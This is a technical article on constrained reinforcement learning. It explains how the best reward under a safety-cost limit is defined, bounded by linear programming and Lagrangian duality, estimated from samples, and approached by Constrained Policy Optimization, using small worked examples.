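# Estimating the highest reward achievable under a safety cost constraint in reinforcement learning

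## The problem and the quantity being estimated

Constrained reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to maximize reward while keeping some measure of harm within a limit. The agent might be a robot arm that must assemble a product without striking the people beside it, or a vehicle that must arrive soon without leaving its lane. Whoever sets the limit wants an agent that stays within it, and usually also wants to know the highest reward achievable under that limit. Researchers have defined this quantity in several ways, and the definitions can give different values for the same problem.

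### Reinforcement learning and the constrained Markov decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the process moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end. The sequence of states, actions and rewards along it is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards is the return. Many papers discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Both the policy and the process can be random, so one policy can produce different returns. The number to maximise is the expected return J(π), the average return over the trajectories the policy could produce.

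Learning methods also need expected returns from a particular state. The value function V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes any action a in s and then follows π. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of a, which measures how much better a is than the policy's average in s.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches a safety cost to each step as well as a reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the general form, with any number of cost functions and a separate limit for each; a policy is feasible if its expected cost return, the expected sum of its costs, stays within every limit. A single cost and a single limit κ are enough here. With J_c(π) for the expected cost return, the problem is to

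maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ.

The constrained optimum J*(κ) is the highest expected return of any policy whose expected cost is at most κ, the limit, also called a threshold or a budget. Raising κ can only add feasible policies, so J*(κ) never falls as κ grows. It stops rising once the limit allows a policy that is optimal without the constraint. If κ is below the lowest expected cost of any policy, no policy is feasible and J*(κ) is undefined.

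The maximum is over policies that may randomise and may remember the past. In the standard discounted case, memory is unnecessary because, under mild technical conditions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state (Achiam and colleagues cite this result). Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when episodes have a fixed length, a policy may also have to depend on the current step. Randomising can be necessary, as it is in the example below.

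In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei give two arguments for limiting cost instead of subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward. First, a designer can't work out which penalty corresponds to the intended safety requirement before running the learning algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful. Second, safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer, and a limit expresses this directly. They concede that somebody still has to write the cost function. If it omits a kind of harm, J*(κ) is still well defined, but it is the highest reward under a constraint that ignores that harm.

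### A one-step example

The methods that follow all use one example, which is small enough to solve by hand. Each episode lasts one step and starts in the same state. The action "slow" earns a reward of 4 at no cost. The action "fast" earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its expected cost is 1. The cost limit κ is 0.5.

A policy for this problem is the probability p of choosing fast. Its expected return is 4(1 − p) + 10p = 4 + 6p, and its expected cost is p, so p can be at most 0.5 under the limit. Since the return rises with p, the best choice is p = 0.5, which gives J*(0.5) = 7. An agent that cannot randomise must always choose slow, which earns 4, because always choosing fast breaks the limit. For a general limit κ, the optimum is 4 + 6κ up to κ = 1 and 10 above that.

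Half of the episodes have a reward of 4 and half have a reward of 10, so no episode has the average reward of 7. A quarter of all episodes have a safety cost of 2, which is four times the limit.

At this optimum, the policy's value is 7 and the action-value of fast is 10, so fast has an advantage of 3. Without a cost limit, a positive advantage always means that the agent can improve by taking the action more often. Here the agent cannot improve that way, because fast also costs 0.5 more than the policy's average and the policy is already at the limit. A learner therefore has to weigh the advantage in reward against the advantage in cost. Most of the methods described later do this with the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how much reward is needed to offset each unit of cost.

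### Three meanings of the best return under a limit

J*(κ) depends only on the problem, not on how long the agent has trained or what data anyone has collected.

A learner that has only a fixed dataset often cannot find the highest expected return achievable under the cost limit, because the dataset may contain nothing about the actions that the best policy would take. Many formulations for fixed data therefore also require the policy to stay near the data. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) writes this condition as D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε, where π_β is the behaviour policy that produced the data, D measures how far one policy departs from another, and ε is a tolerance. *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method that steers a policy by learned targets for reward and cost, uses the same kind of condition. The learner then aims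 for the highest expected return among policies that satisfy both the cost limit and this condition.

This second optimum cannot exceed J*(κ) and may be much lower. If the behaviour policy chose "fast" in 10% of episodes, and the learner may shift at most 20 percentage points of probability from one action to the other, then p can reach 0.3 and the best return is 5.8. If the behaviour policy instead chose "fast" in 90% of episodes, the learner can lower p only to 0.7, where the expected cost is 0.7, so no policy satisfies both conditions even though "slow" was available. The choice of D also affects whether the agent can try an action that is absent from the data. A cap on shifted probability allows this, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice for D, becomes infinite as soon as π gives any probability to such an action.

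The return of the best recorded trajectory is a different quantity because it describes a single episode, not a policy's average. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the dataset Pareto frontier PF(κ) as the highest return of any recorded trajectory whose cost return is at most κ. In the example, one recorded fast episode that happened to have cost 0 makes PF(0.5) equal 10, which no policy within the limit can average. If the dataset holds only slow episodes, PF(0.5) is 4. The frontier can therefore be above or below the constrained optimum.

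A paper's name for its estimate of the best return under a cost limit does not always show whether the estimate refers to all policies, to policies near the data, or to single past episodes, so readers have to check. For example, *GAS* first defines its "maximum achievable return-to-go" from a given state as the largest remaining reward among recorded continuations whose remaining cost is within the requested amount. Liu and colleagues warn that rare "lucky" transitions, with high reward and low cost, inflate this maximum when the process is random, so they fit a less extreme statistic instead.

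### Limits on the average, limits on every episode, and zero cost

The CMDP limit applies to the average total cost. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wachi, Shen and Sui also describe six other formulations, including one in which the total cost must stay within the limit with probability one. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues argue for this stricter version in *Sauté RL* (2022), using the example of landing a plane, where a 0.99 probability of success may not be good enough.

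In the example the two readings of the limit give these best returns:

| Limit | Limit on expected cost | Limit on the cost of every episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |

If every episode must cost at most 0.5, the agent can never choose fast, because half of the fast episodes cost 2. Requiring zero cost in every episode leads to the same policy and the same return of 4. The two kinds of limit would agree in the first row for any problem without negative costs, because such costs average 0 only if practically all of them are 0. Zero cost is therefore a special case of both kinds of limit, and results about it do not carry over to an average limit above 0.

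In longer episodes, an every-episode limit above zero lets the agent incur some cost, and the best action then depends on how much it has already incurred. Sootla and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state. They also give evidence that the difference between average and every-episode limits matters in practice. On a double-pendulum balancing task, which they designed so that doing well at the task conflicts with safety, two methods built for average limits met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Cost varied widely between individual episodes. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the every-episode limit can be too restrictive for some applications, and Wachi and colleagues note that formulations requiring the limit to hold with probability one usually earn less reward.

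A limit on the probability that anything goes wrong falls between the average and the every-episode rule. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require a robot to stay within a safe set of states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They stress that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost, although such a limit can imply it if the cost is suitably chosen. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues also use, so a limit on that expected number also limits the probability.

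A variation on the example shows why the equivalence fails. If fast instead costs 200 with probability 1 in 200 and nothing otherwise, its expected cost is still 1 and J*(0.5) is still 7. But under the optimal policy, 1 episode in 400 now incurs a cost, down from 1 in 4, and that cost is a hundred times larger. An expected-cost limit does not distinguish the two cases. With the original costs, a 10% cap on the chance of incurring any cost would limit p to 0.2 and the return to 5.2.

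### Discounted and undiscounted cost

Costs, like rewards, can be discounted or undiscounted. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes discounted, mean-valued and probabilistic versions of a cumulative limit, and researchers choose among them largely according to their purpose. Achiam and colleagues discount costs over an infinite horizon, which suits the theory. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues sum undiscounted costs over a fixed-length episode, as does the 2023 paper on the constrained decision transformer.

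The same cost limit allows different amounts of cost under the discounted and undiscounted conventions. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps has an undiscounted cost return of 1,000, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted cost return is about 100. At that discount factor, a cost at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of the same cost at the start, so a policy can satisfy a discounted limit by delaying harm. A method that learns discounted cost values but has to meet an undiscounted limit must convert between them, and a conversion that assumes a steady rate of cost is inaccurate when costs are concentrated early or late.

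The discounted sum of costs can also be interpreted as an undiscounted one. If the episode ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, it is still running at step t with probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted sum of costs equals the expected discounted sum. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) relies on this equivalence, which holds when the episode length is random and geometrically distributed, but not when it is fixed. The issue does not arise in the one-step example.

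### Learning by interaction and learning from a dataset

The agent has to estimate the transition probabilities and expected costs from experience. If it learns by interaction, it can try an action again whenever its estimate is poor, but doing so can cause harm. Many algorithms guarantee only that the final policy will satisfy the expected-cost limit. Vignola and colleagues require every policy the agent uses while learning to satisfy it too. To make this possible, they assume enough prior knowledge to certify at least one policy as safe, with some margin, before learning begins.

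Learning from a fixed dataset, or offline learning, causes no harm during training because the agent does not act, as Wachi and colleagues remark. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same objective and expected-cost limit as before, but the learner has only trajectories from unknown or suboptimal behaviour policies. These trajectories may include few examples of the relevant situations, and the learner has no way to test a doubtful estimate.

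Errors in the cost estimate are especially damaging. Liu and colleagues (2023) point out that a uniform bias in estimated returns need not change which policy comes out best, whereas any bias in estimated cost shifts the constraint boundary, because the learner compares that estimate with a fixed number. Suppose a dataset for the slow/fast problem holds 25 fast episodes, of which 10 happened to cost 2, an unremarkable result when the true probability is one half. The learner estimates the expected cost of fast at 0.8, concludes that it may choose fast with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and reports a best return of 7.75. The policy does earn 7.75 on average, but its true expected cost is 0.625, which exceeds the limit of 0.5.

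## Exact solutions by linear programming and duality

When the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are known, finding J*(κ) is an optimisation problem that requires no learning. Such constrained models are decades old. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 1982 application to highway management. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, cite a 1989 paper by Ross showing that deterministic policies can be suboptimal. Later papers usually take the framework from Eitan Altman's work of 1998 and 1999, chiefly his monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999).

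### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Policies are awkward to optimise over directly because the expected return is not a linear function of the action probabilities. A small problem from *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows this. At each step the agent either continues, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5, or stops, for a reward of 4 and no cost, after which there are no more rewards or costs. With γ = 0.9, always continuing has a discounted return of 80, and stopping at once has a return of 4. An agent that chooses each action with probability 0.5 at every step gets about 10.9, far below the midpoint of 42, because it usually stops within a few steps.

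The way round this is to describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Expected return and expected cost are then weighted sums, J(π) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) and J_c(π) = Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a), and both are linear in μ.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, since the agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. For every state s′, μ must therefore satisfy a flow constraint,

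Σₐ μ(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a),

where ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts starts and arrivals. Any non-negative μ that satisfies these equations belongs to a policy, which is easy to recover: π(a | s) is μ(s, a) divided by the sum of μ(s, b) over all actions b. The constrained problem becomes a linear program:

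maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ κ, the flow constraint for every state, and μ(s, a) ≥ 0.

The slow/fast problem has two variables, μ(slow) and μ(fast), which must sum to 1. The program maximises 4μ(slow) + 10μ(fast) subject to μ(fast) ≤ 0.5. At the solution, both variables equal 0.5 and the objective is 7.

Because all the constraints are linear, the average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. In the stop/continue problem, always continuing has μ(continue) = 10 and stopping at once has μ(stop) = 1. Their average has μ(continue) = 5 and μ(stop) = 0.5, which is the occupancy measure of the policy that stops with probability 0.5/5.5 = 1/11 at each step. This policy's return is 42, the same as for an agent that tosses a fair coin once at the start to choose between always continuing and stopping at once. Most of the theory below depends on this equivalence.

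### Randomisation in the optimal policy

A linear program that has an optimal solution has one at a corner of the feasible region. At a corner, the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints, other than μ ≥ 0, that hold with equality. Here that means one flow constraint for each state the agent visits, plus one for the cost limit. Each visited state needs at least one positive variable, so at most one state can have two. So with a single cost limit, some optimal policy is deterministic in every state except possibly one, where it mixes two actions. The slow/fast problem has only one state, and the mixing happens there.

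Rozada and colleagues observe that acting at random is often unacceptable in safety-critical systems. Requiring a deterministic policy lowers the return (from 7 to 4 in the example) and makes the problem harder. Computing the best deterministic policy in CMDPs with finitely many states and actions is NP-complete, so no fast general algorithm is known.

When states vary continuously, restricting the agent to deterministic policies does not always lower the highest achievable reward. Building on results by Feinberg and Piunovskiy, Rozada and colleagues show that if no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after a transition, deterministic policies can achieve every combination of return and cost that random ones can, because the state itself supplies the randomness. If the agent in the slow/fast problem also had a thermometer whose exact reading was unpredictable and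 irrelevant to the task, the rule "fast when the reading is below its median" would be deterministic and earn 7.

### Upper and lower bounds from the Lagrangian

The linear program needs a variable for every pair of state and action, which rules it out for most robots. Duality replaces it with a series of ordinary problems that have no cost limit. The Lagrangian charges the agent a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of expected cost above the limit, and credits it at the same rate for each unit below:

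L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − κ).

The dual function d(λ) is the maximum of L(π, λ) over all policies. Since λκ is the same for every policy, computing d(λ) means solving a Markov decision process with reward r − λc and adding λκ to its optimal value.

For any λ, d(λ) is at least J*(κ). A feasible policy has J_c(π) − κ ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is no lower than its return, and the maximum over all policies is no lower than the best of these. Any feasible policy also gives a lower bound, namely its own return. In the slow/fast problem, slow scores 4 and fast scores 10 − λ, so

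d(λ) = max(4, 10 − λ) + 0.5λ.

| λ | Best action at this price | d(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fast | 10 |
| 3 | fast | 8.5 |
| 6 | either | 7 |
| 8 | slow | 8 |
| 10 | slow | 9 |

In the example, the dual at λ = 5 is 7.5, and choosing fast with probability 0.4 is feasible and earns 6.4, so J*(0.5) must lie between 6.4 and 7.5. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest upper bound. This problem is convex because d is a maximum of straight lines, and its solution here is λ = 6, with value 7.

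The upper bound needs the true maximum of the Lagrangian. If a learning algorithm at λ = 3 gets stuck on slow, it computes 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, which is not an upper bound because the optimum is 7. The lower bound needs the policy's true expected cost. A learner that underestimates this cost may report a return that no feasible policy achieves.

### Concavity and the meaning of the multiplier

J*(κ) is a concave function of the limit κ, so each additional unit of permitted cost adds no more reward than the unit before it. Suppose a fair coin flip at the start of each episode determines whether to follow the best policy for a limit κ₁ or the best policy for a limit κ₂. The expected cost is then at most the average of κ₁ and κ₂, and the expected return is the average of J*(κ₁) and J*(κ₂). The optimum for the average limit is therefore at least as high as this return. Biased coins extend the argument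 to every limit between κ₁ and κ₂.

The optimal multiplier is the slope of this curve. For a fixed λ, the dual bound is a straight line in κ with slope λ, and it lies on or above J*(κ) everywhere. If λ is optimal for some limit κ, the line touches the curve there, so for every other limit κ′

J*(κ′) ≤ J*(κ) + λ(κ′ − κ).

In the example, at κ = 0.5 this gives 4 + 6κ′, which is exact up to κ′ = 1 and too high for larger κ′. At κ = 1 the slope drops from 6 to 0, so every λ between 0 and 6 is optimal.

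Solving the problem exactly for one limit therefore bounds the best return for all limits. Concavity also provides a check on methods that estimate the best return for many limits at once. If an estimated curve becomes steeper anywhere as κ grows, it cannot be J*(κ).

### Why the duality gap is zero

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest dual bound and J*(κ). *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this gap is zero for discounted CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies every limit (Slater's condition).

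The proof starts from a standard result of convex analysis that the duality gap is zero if Slater's condition holds and the optimal value is a concave function of the limits. A concave curve has a straight line through each interior point that stays on or above the curve, and the slope of that line is the multiplier that closes the gap. Paternain and colleagues use occupancy measures to prove concavity for policies that depend only on the current state. Such a policy cannot choose between two others at random at the start of an episode and then follow the chosen one throughout. Borkar had shown in 1988 that the set of all occupancy measures is convex and compact. A weighted average of the measures of two optimal policies is therefore the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose return and costs are the same weighted averages.

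If costs are never negative, no policy has an expected cost below 0, so Slater's condition always fails at a limit of κ = 0 and the theorem does not apply. With finitely many states and actions, the duality theorem for linear programs still guarantees that some λ makes the bound exact. In the slow/fast problem, the dual at κ = 0 is max(4, 10 − λ), which equals the true optimum of 4 for every λ ≥ 6. With continuous actions, there may be no such λ. Suppose an agent can choose any speed x between 0 and 1, with reward √x and cost x. Then J*(κ) = √κ, which is infinitely steep at 0. For λ ≥ 0.5, the dual at κ = 0 is 1/(4λ), which approaches the true value of 0 as λ grows but never reaches it.

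### What a neural network gives up

The zero-gap theorem covers all policies, whereas a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues assume that the network can imitate any policy to within ε, where ε limits the total difference in action probabilities in every state. Small differences could accumulate over an infinite horizon, but discounting keeps the resulting difference in occupancy, normalised to sum to 1, within ε/(1 − γ). The minimum of the dual over networks is then at most J*(κ), so it is no longer an upper bound. Measured on the scale of a single step's reward (the return times 1 − γ), it falls short by at most

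(B_r + λB_c) · ε/(1 − γ),

where B_r and B_c are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit.

The shortfall goes to zero as networks become more expressive, but the guarantee is weak for long horizons. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001, rewards and costs of at most 1, and λ = 6, the formula allows a shortfall of 0.7 on a scale where no policy can score above 1. Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that commonly used networks do not meet the assumption, because they generally output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't represent an even split between a very low and a very high speed without also assigning probability to the speeds in between.

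Optimisation adds a separate error. The Lagrangian is not concave in the network's parameters, so Paternain and colleagues assume a learning algorithm that comes within δ of its maximum, and their convergence bound includes δ. They tested this on a grid where the agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm maximised the Lagrangian exactly for each λ, the duality gap effectively vanished. The gap shrank more slowly when a single policy-gradient step replaced the exact solution, as in most practical multiplier methods. Merging neighbouring grid cells, which forced the policy to treat them alike, widened the gap, and with the coarsest merging the agent could not learn a successful policy.

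### From the multiplier to a policy

Even a perfect solution of the dual problem may not identify a good policy. At λ = 6 in the slow/fast problem, both actions score 4, so every probability p of choosing fast maximises the Lagrangian. An algorithm that maximises it might return "always slow", which earns only 4, or "always fast", which has a cost of 1 and exceeds the limit of 0.5. Changing λ slightly does not help, because fast is the only best action just below 6 and slow is the only best action just above it. The multiplier gives the correct value of 7 but not the policy that achieves it. In this example, requiring the expected cost to equal 0.5 gives that policy, p = 0.5. In a large problem, a standard solver returns one maximising policy and does not identify the others that tie with it.

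Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this problem occurs in ordinary tasks. In their example, a robot moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and should otherwise be at the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step is optimal and divides its time equally among the three places. No choice of fixed rewards for visiting the regions makes a learner find this policy. If a visit to either region is worth less than a visit to the base, the robot always returns to the base immediately and spends half its time there. If a visit is worth more, it stays in one region. If all three are worth the same, every policy earns the same reward.

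Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep adjusting the multiplier λ while the agent is in use. The agent follows the best policy for the current λ for a fixed number of steps, then raises λ if the cost in that period was above the limit or lowers it if the cost was below. They include λ in the state and train the policy over a range of its values. They prove that the long-run average cost then satisfies the limit with probability one, and that the long-run average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size of the adjustment and B is the largest difference between a single step's cost and the limit. The proof assumes Slater's condition and an unbiased estimate of the average cost from each period. The guarantee applies only while the adjustment continues. If the adjustment stops and the agent keeps its current policy, that policy may be "always fast".

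Suppose the agent faces the slow/fast problem repeatedly and adjusts λ after each episode with η = 0.1. It chooses fast when λ is below 6, which raises λ by 0.05 per episode on average, and slow when λ is above 6, which lowers λ by 0.05. Over many episodes it chooses each action half the time, for an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 0.5. But if λ starts at 0, as in the published algorithm, the agent chooses fast for roughly the first 120 episodes, at twice the permitted cost. A guarantee about the long-run average doesn't rule this out, so anyone deploying the system briefly would need to start from a better λ.

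Rozada and colleagues instead alter the objective to remove ties. They add a small penalty on large actions and a quadratic term in λ. They prove that, under further assumptions about the action values, the policy and the multiplier both converge without averaging over earlier policies. The resulting policy is optimal for the altered problem but only approximately optimal for the original.

### Peak costs and hard budgets

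The zero-gap proof depends on expected total cost being linear in the occupancy measure, and other safety limits lack this property. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues show that a gap can appear in the stop/continue problem when the limit is on peak cost, the largest cost at any single step. They require the expected peak to be at most 0.4. A policy that stops with probability p at each step has a peak of 0.5 if it continues at least once and 0 otherwise, so its expected peak is (1 − p)/2. To meet the limit, p must be at least 0.2, and the best return is then 180/7, or about 25.7. The minimum of the dual is 64.8, so the gap is about 39.

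The argument fails for peak cost because policies with the same occupancy measure can have different peak costs. A policy that tosses a fair coin once, then either continues forever or stops immediately, has an expected peak cost of 0.25. A policy that stops with probability 1/11 at each step has the same occupancy measure but an expected peak cost of about 0.45.

The counterexample covers only policies that use the same probabilities at every step. An agent that can remember its first choice can continue forever with probability 0.8 and otherwise stop at once. Its expected peak cost is 0.4 and its return is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4 = 64.8, which equals the dual value. The Lagrangian therefore gives the correct optimum over all policies in this problem, but a network that sees only the current state cannot attain it, so 64.8 would be a badly misleading target for such a network. For limits on peak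 cost, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues propose a different objective, which improves either the scaled reward or the excess of peak cost over the limit, whichever is worse at the moment. With a suitable scale, its optimal policy earns at least as much as the constrained optimum and exceeds the limit by at most a chosen tolerance.

When no episode may exceed the budget, the Lagrangian optimum can be too high, because the Lagrangian only requires the average cost to stay within the budget. Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, studies this problem for choosing diagnostic medical tests under a hard limit on their total price. Bingham bounds the excess by λ(c₂ − c₁), where c₁ and c₂ are the cost levels on either side of the budget that the optimal policy randomises between. If fast always cost 1, the slow/fast problem with κ = 0.5 would have an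 optimum of 7 under an average budget and 4 under a hard budget. The difference is 3, and the bound is 6 × (1 − 0) = 6. The bound does not extend to the original problem, in which fast costs 0 or 2. With κ = 1.5, the multiplier λ is 0, so the bound would be 0, but the two optima are 10 and 4.

### How many samples an unknown model requires

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many samples are enough when the transition probabilities are unknown but a simulator can draw the next state for any state and action the learner chooses. They distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's return must be within ε of J*(κ) and its expected cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, the return must be equally good and the expected cost may not exceed the limit at all. With S states, A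 actions, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the numbers of samples are, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

| Goal | Samples |
|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) |
| Strict feasibility | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²) |

Here ζ, the Slater constant, is the margin by which the safest policy stays below the cost limit. The requirement for the relaxed goal is the same as for a problem with no cost limit. For the strict goal, Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

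The difference comes from the safety margin that a strict learner needs. The learner that estimated the cost of fast as 0.8 instead of 1 broke the limit because it aimed for an expected cost of exactly 0.5. Had it aimed for 0.4, it would have chosen fast with probability 0.5 and stayed within the limit. Each unit of margin lowers the reward by about λ. By concavity, λ is at most 1/((1 − γ)ζ), because tightening the limit by ζ cannot lower the return by more than its largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). To lose no more than ε, the learner must keep its margin below about ε(1 − γ)ζ and estimate expected costs to that accuracy. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, which produces the extra factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). For γ = 0.99, that factor is 100 if the safest policy is 10 units below the limit, and 10,000 if it is 1 unit below.

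Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm samples every state and action equally often, builds a model from the counts, and solves that model with a slightly looser or tighter limit, depending on the goal. To do this, it solves a sequence of ordinary problems while adjusting λ, then returns a random mixture of all the policies it found. The mixture also handles ties.

Later papers extend these results to other settings. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) adopts the same two goals for problems represented by a set of features instead of a table of states. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) approximates long-run averages with a discounted problem, and its sample requirement for strict feasibility again grows with 1/(ε²ζ²). *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers learners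 that have no simulator and must act in episodes of H steps. It gives sample requirements of SAH³/ε² for the relaxed goal and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for the strict one, which grow in the same way as those with a simulator.

These counts concern the policy at the end of training, not the harm done during training. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) measures that harm by adding up, over T episodes, the amount by which each policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, without letting unusually safe episodes offset unsafe ones. An agent that alternates between "always slow" and "always fast" meets the limit of 0.5 on average, but its total violation by this measure grows by an average of 0.25 per episode. In 2020, Efroni and colleagues achieved a total violation and a total loss of reward proportional to √T by solving linear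 programs over occupancy measures, but this is slow in practice. Stradi and colleagues obtain the same rate with a more efficient method that improves the policy directly. At that rate, the average violation per episode falls tenfold when T grows a hundredfold.

Faster rates are possible against a weaker standard. Singh (2021), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs*, proves that losses grow only logarithmically with time when measured against the best policy on a finite grid. The grid generally omits the exact optimum, and Singh counts cost as excessive only when it exceeds that of the lowest-cost grid policy that breaks the limit.

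With a fixed dataset, there is no simulator and no way to collect more episodes, so none of these counts applies directly. Any guarantee has to depend on how well the data cover the states and actions that the best policy would use. COptiDICE, a method for fixed datasets, makes this dependence explicit by estimating the ratio of the learned policy's occupancy measure to that of the data.

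## Constrained policy optimisation through interaction, 2017 to 2022

A robot controlled by a neural network usually has no table of transition probabilities and no solver that maximises the Lagrangian exactly, so it has to run its current policy, record the rewards and costs, and adjust the network. If a policy it finds this way satisfies the cost limit, that policy's return is a lower bound on J*(κ). None of the methods below computes an upper bound, so a low return may mean that the limit is strict or that the learning went badly.

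### Predicting the cost of a new policy

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes the policy in small steps and tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. It therefore has to predict the cost of a new policy π′ from data that the old policy π produced. An exact identity links the two:

J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

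Here A_c is the cost advantage, the amount by which action a raises the expected cost above π's average in state s. The actions come from π′, and each state counts in proportion to the discounted time that π′ spends there. The learner has no data on which states π′ will visit, so CPO's estimate, the surrogate, instead weights each state by the discounted time that π spends there.

The surrogate can be far too low when a policy changes in several states at once. Suppose an agent first decides whether to drive onto an icy road and, once there, whether to speed. Speeding on the ice costs 1. The old policy does each with probability 0.1, for an expected cost of 0.01. The new policy does each with probability 0.5, for an expected cost of 0.25. The surrogate predicts only 0.09, because it gives little weight to the change in behaviour on the ice, where the old policy rarely went. The error vanishes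 for very small changes. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which presents a later method built on the same kind of step, notes that the surrogate and the true quantity have the same value and the same gradient at the current policy.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

J_c(π′) ≤ J_c(π) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + 2γε_c · E[D_TV] / (1 − γ)².

Both expectations now average over the states that π visits. D_TV is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probability in a state, and ε_c is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of π′. The same argument gives a lower bound on the new return, with the last term subtracted.

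An update that maximised the lower bound on return while holding the upper bound on cost below κ would never reduce the return and never break the limit, provided the first policy was feasible. But the error term is so large for discount factors near 1 that the steps might be tiny. CPO drops the error term and instead caps the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old policies at a small number δ. The policies within this cap form the trust region. Each update solves

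maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ κ and average KL divergence ≤ δ,

where π_k is the current policy and A is the advantage in reward.

### The approximate update

Even this problem is too expensive to solve directly for a network with thousands of parameters θ. CPO replaces the return and the cost by their linear approximations around the current parameters θ_k and the KL divergence by a quadratic one:

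maximise gᵀ(θ − θ_k)

subject to c + bᵀ(θ − θ_k) ≤ 0 and ½(θ − θ_k)ᵀH(θ − θ_k) ≤ δ.

The vectors g and b are the gradients of the surrogate return and cost, c is the current cost minus the limit, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence. This problem is convex, and its solution is

θ = θ_k + H⁻¹(g − λb)/η,

where λ is the price of cost, as before, and η is a second multiplier, which belongs to the trust region. With a single cost limit, both multipliers have an explicit formula. CPO computes them afresh at every update, so they carry no memory of earlier violations. It also avoids inverting H, which has as many rows as the network has parameters, and approximates the products H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b by an iterative method called conjugate gradient.

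In the slow/fast problem, with p itself as the parameter, the quadratic approximation allows p to move by at most √(2δp(1 − p)) per update. If δ = 0.01 and p starts at 0.1, the first update raises p to about 0.14 and the sixth raises it to 0.44. The trust region would allow the seventh update to reach 0.51, but the cost constraint stops p at 0.5, the true optimum.

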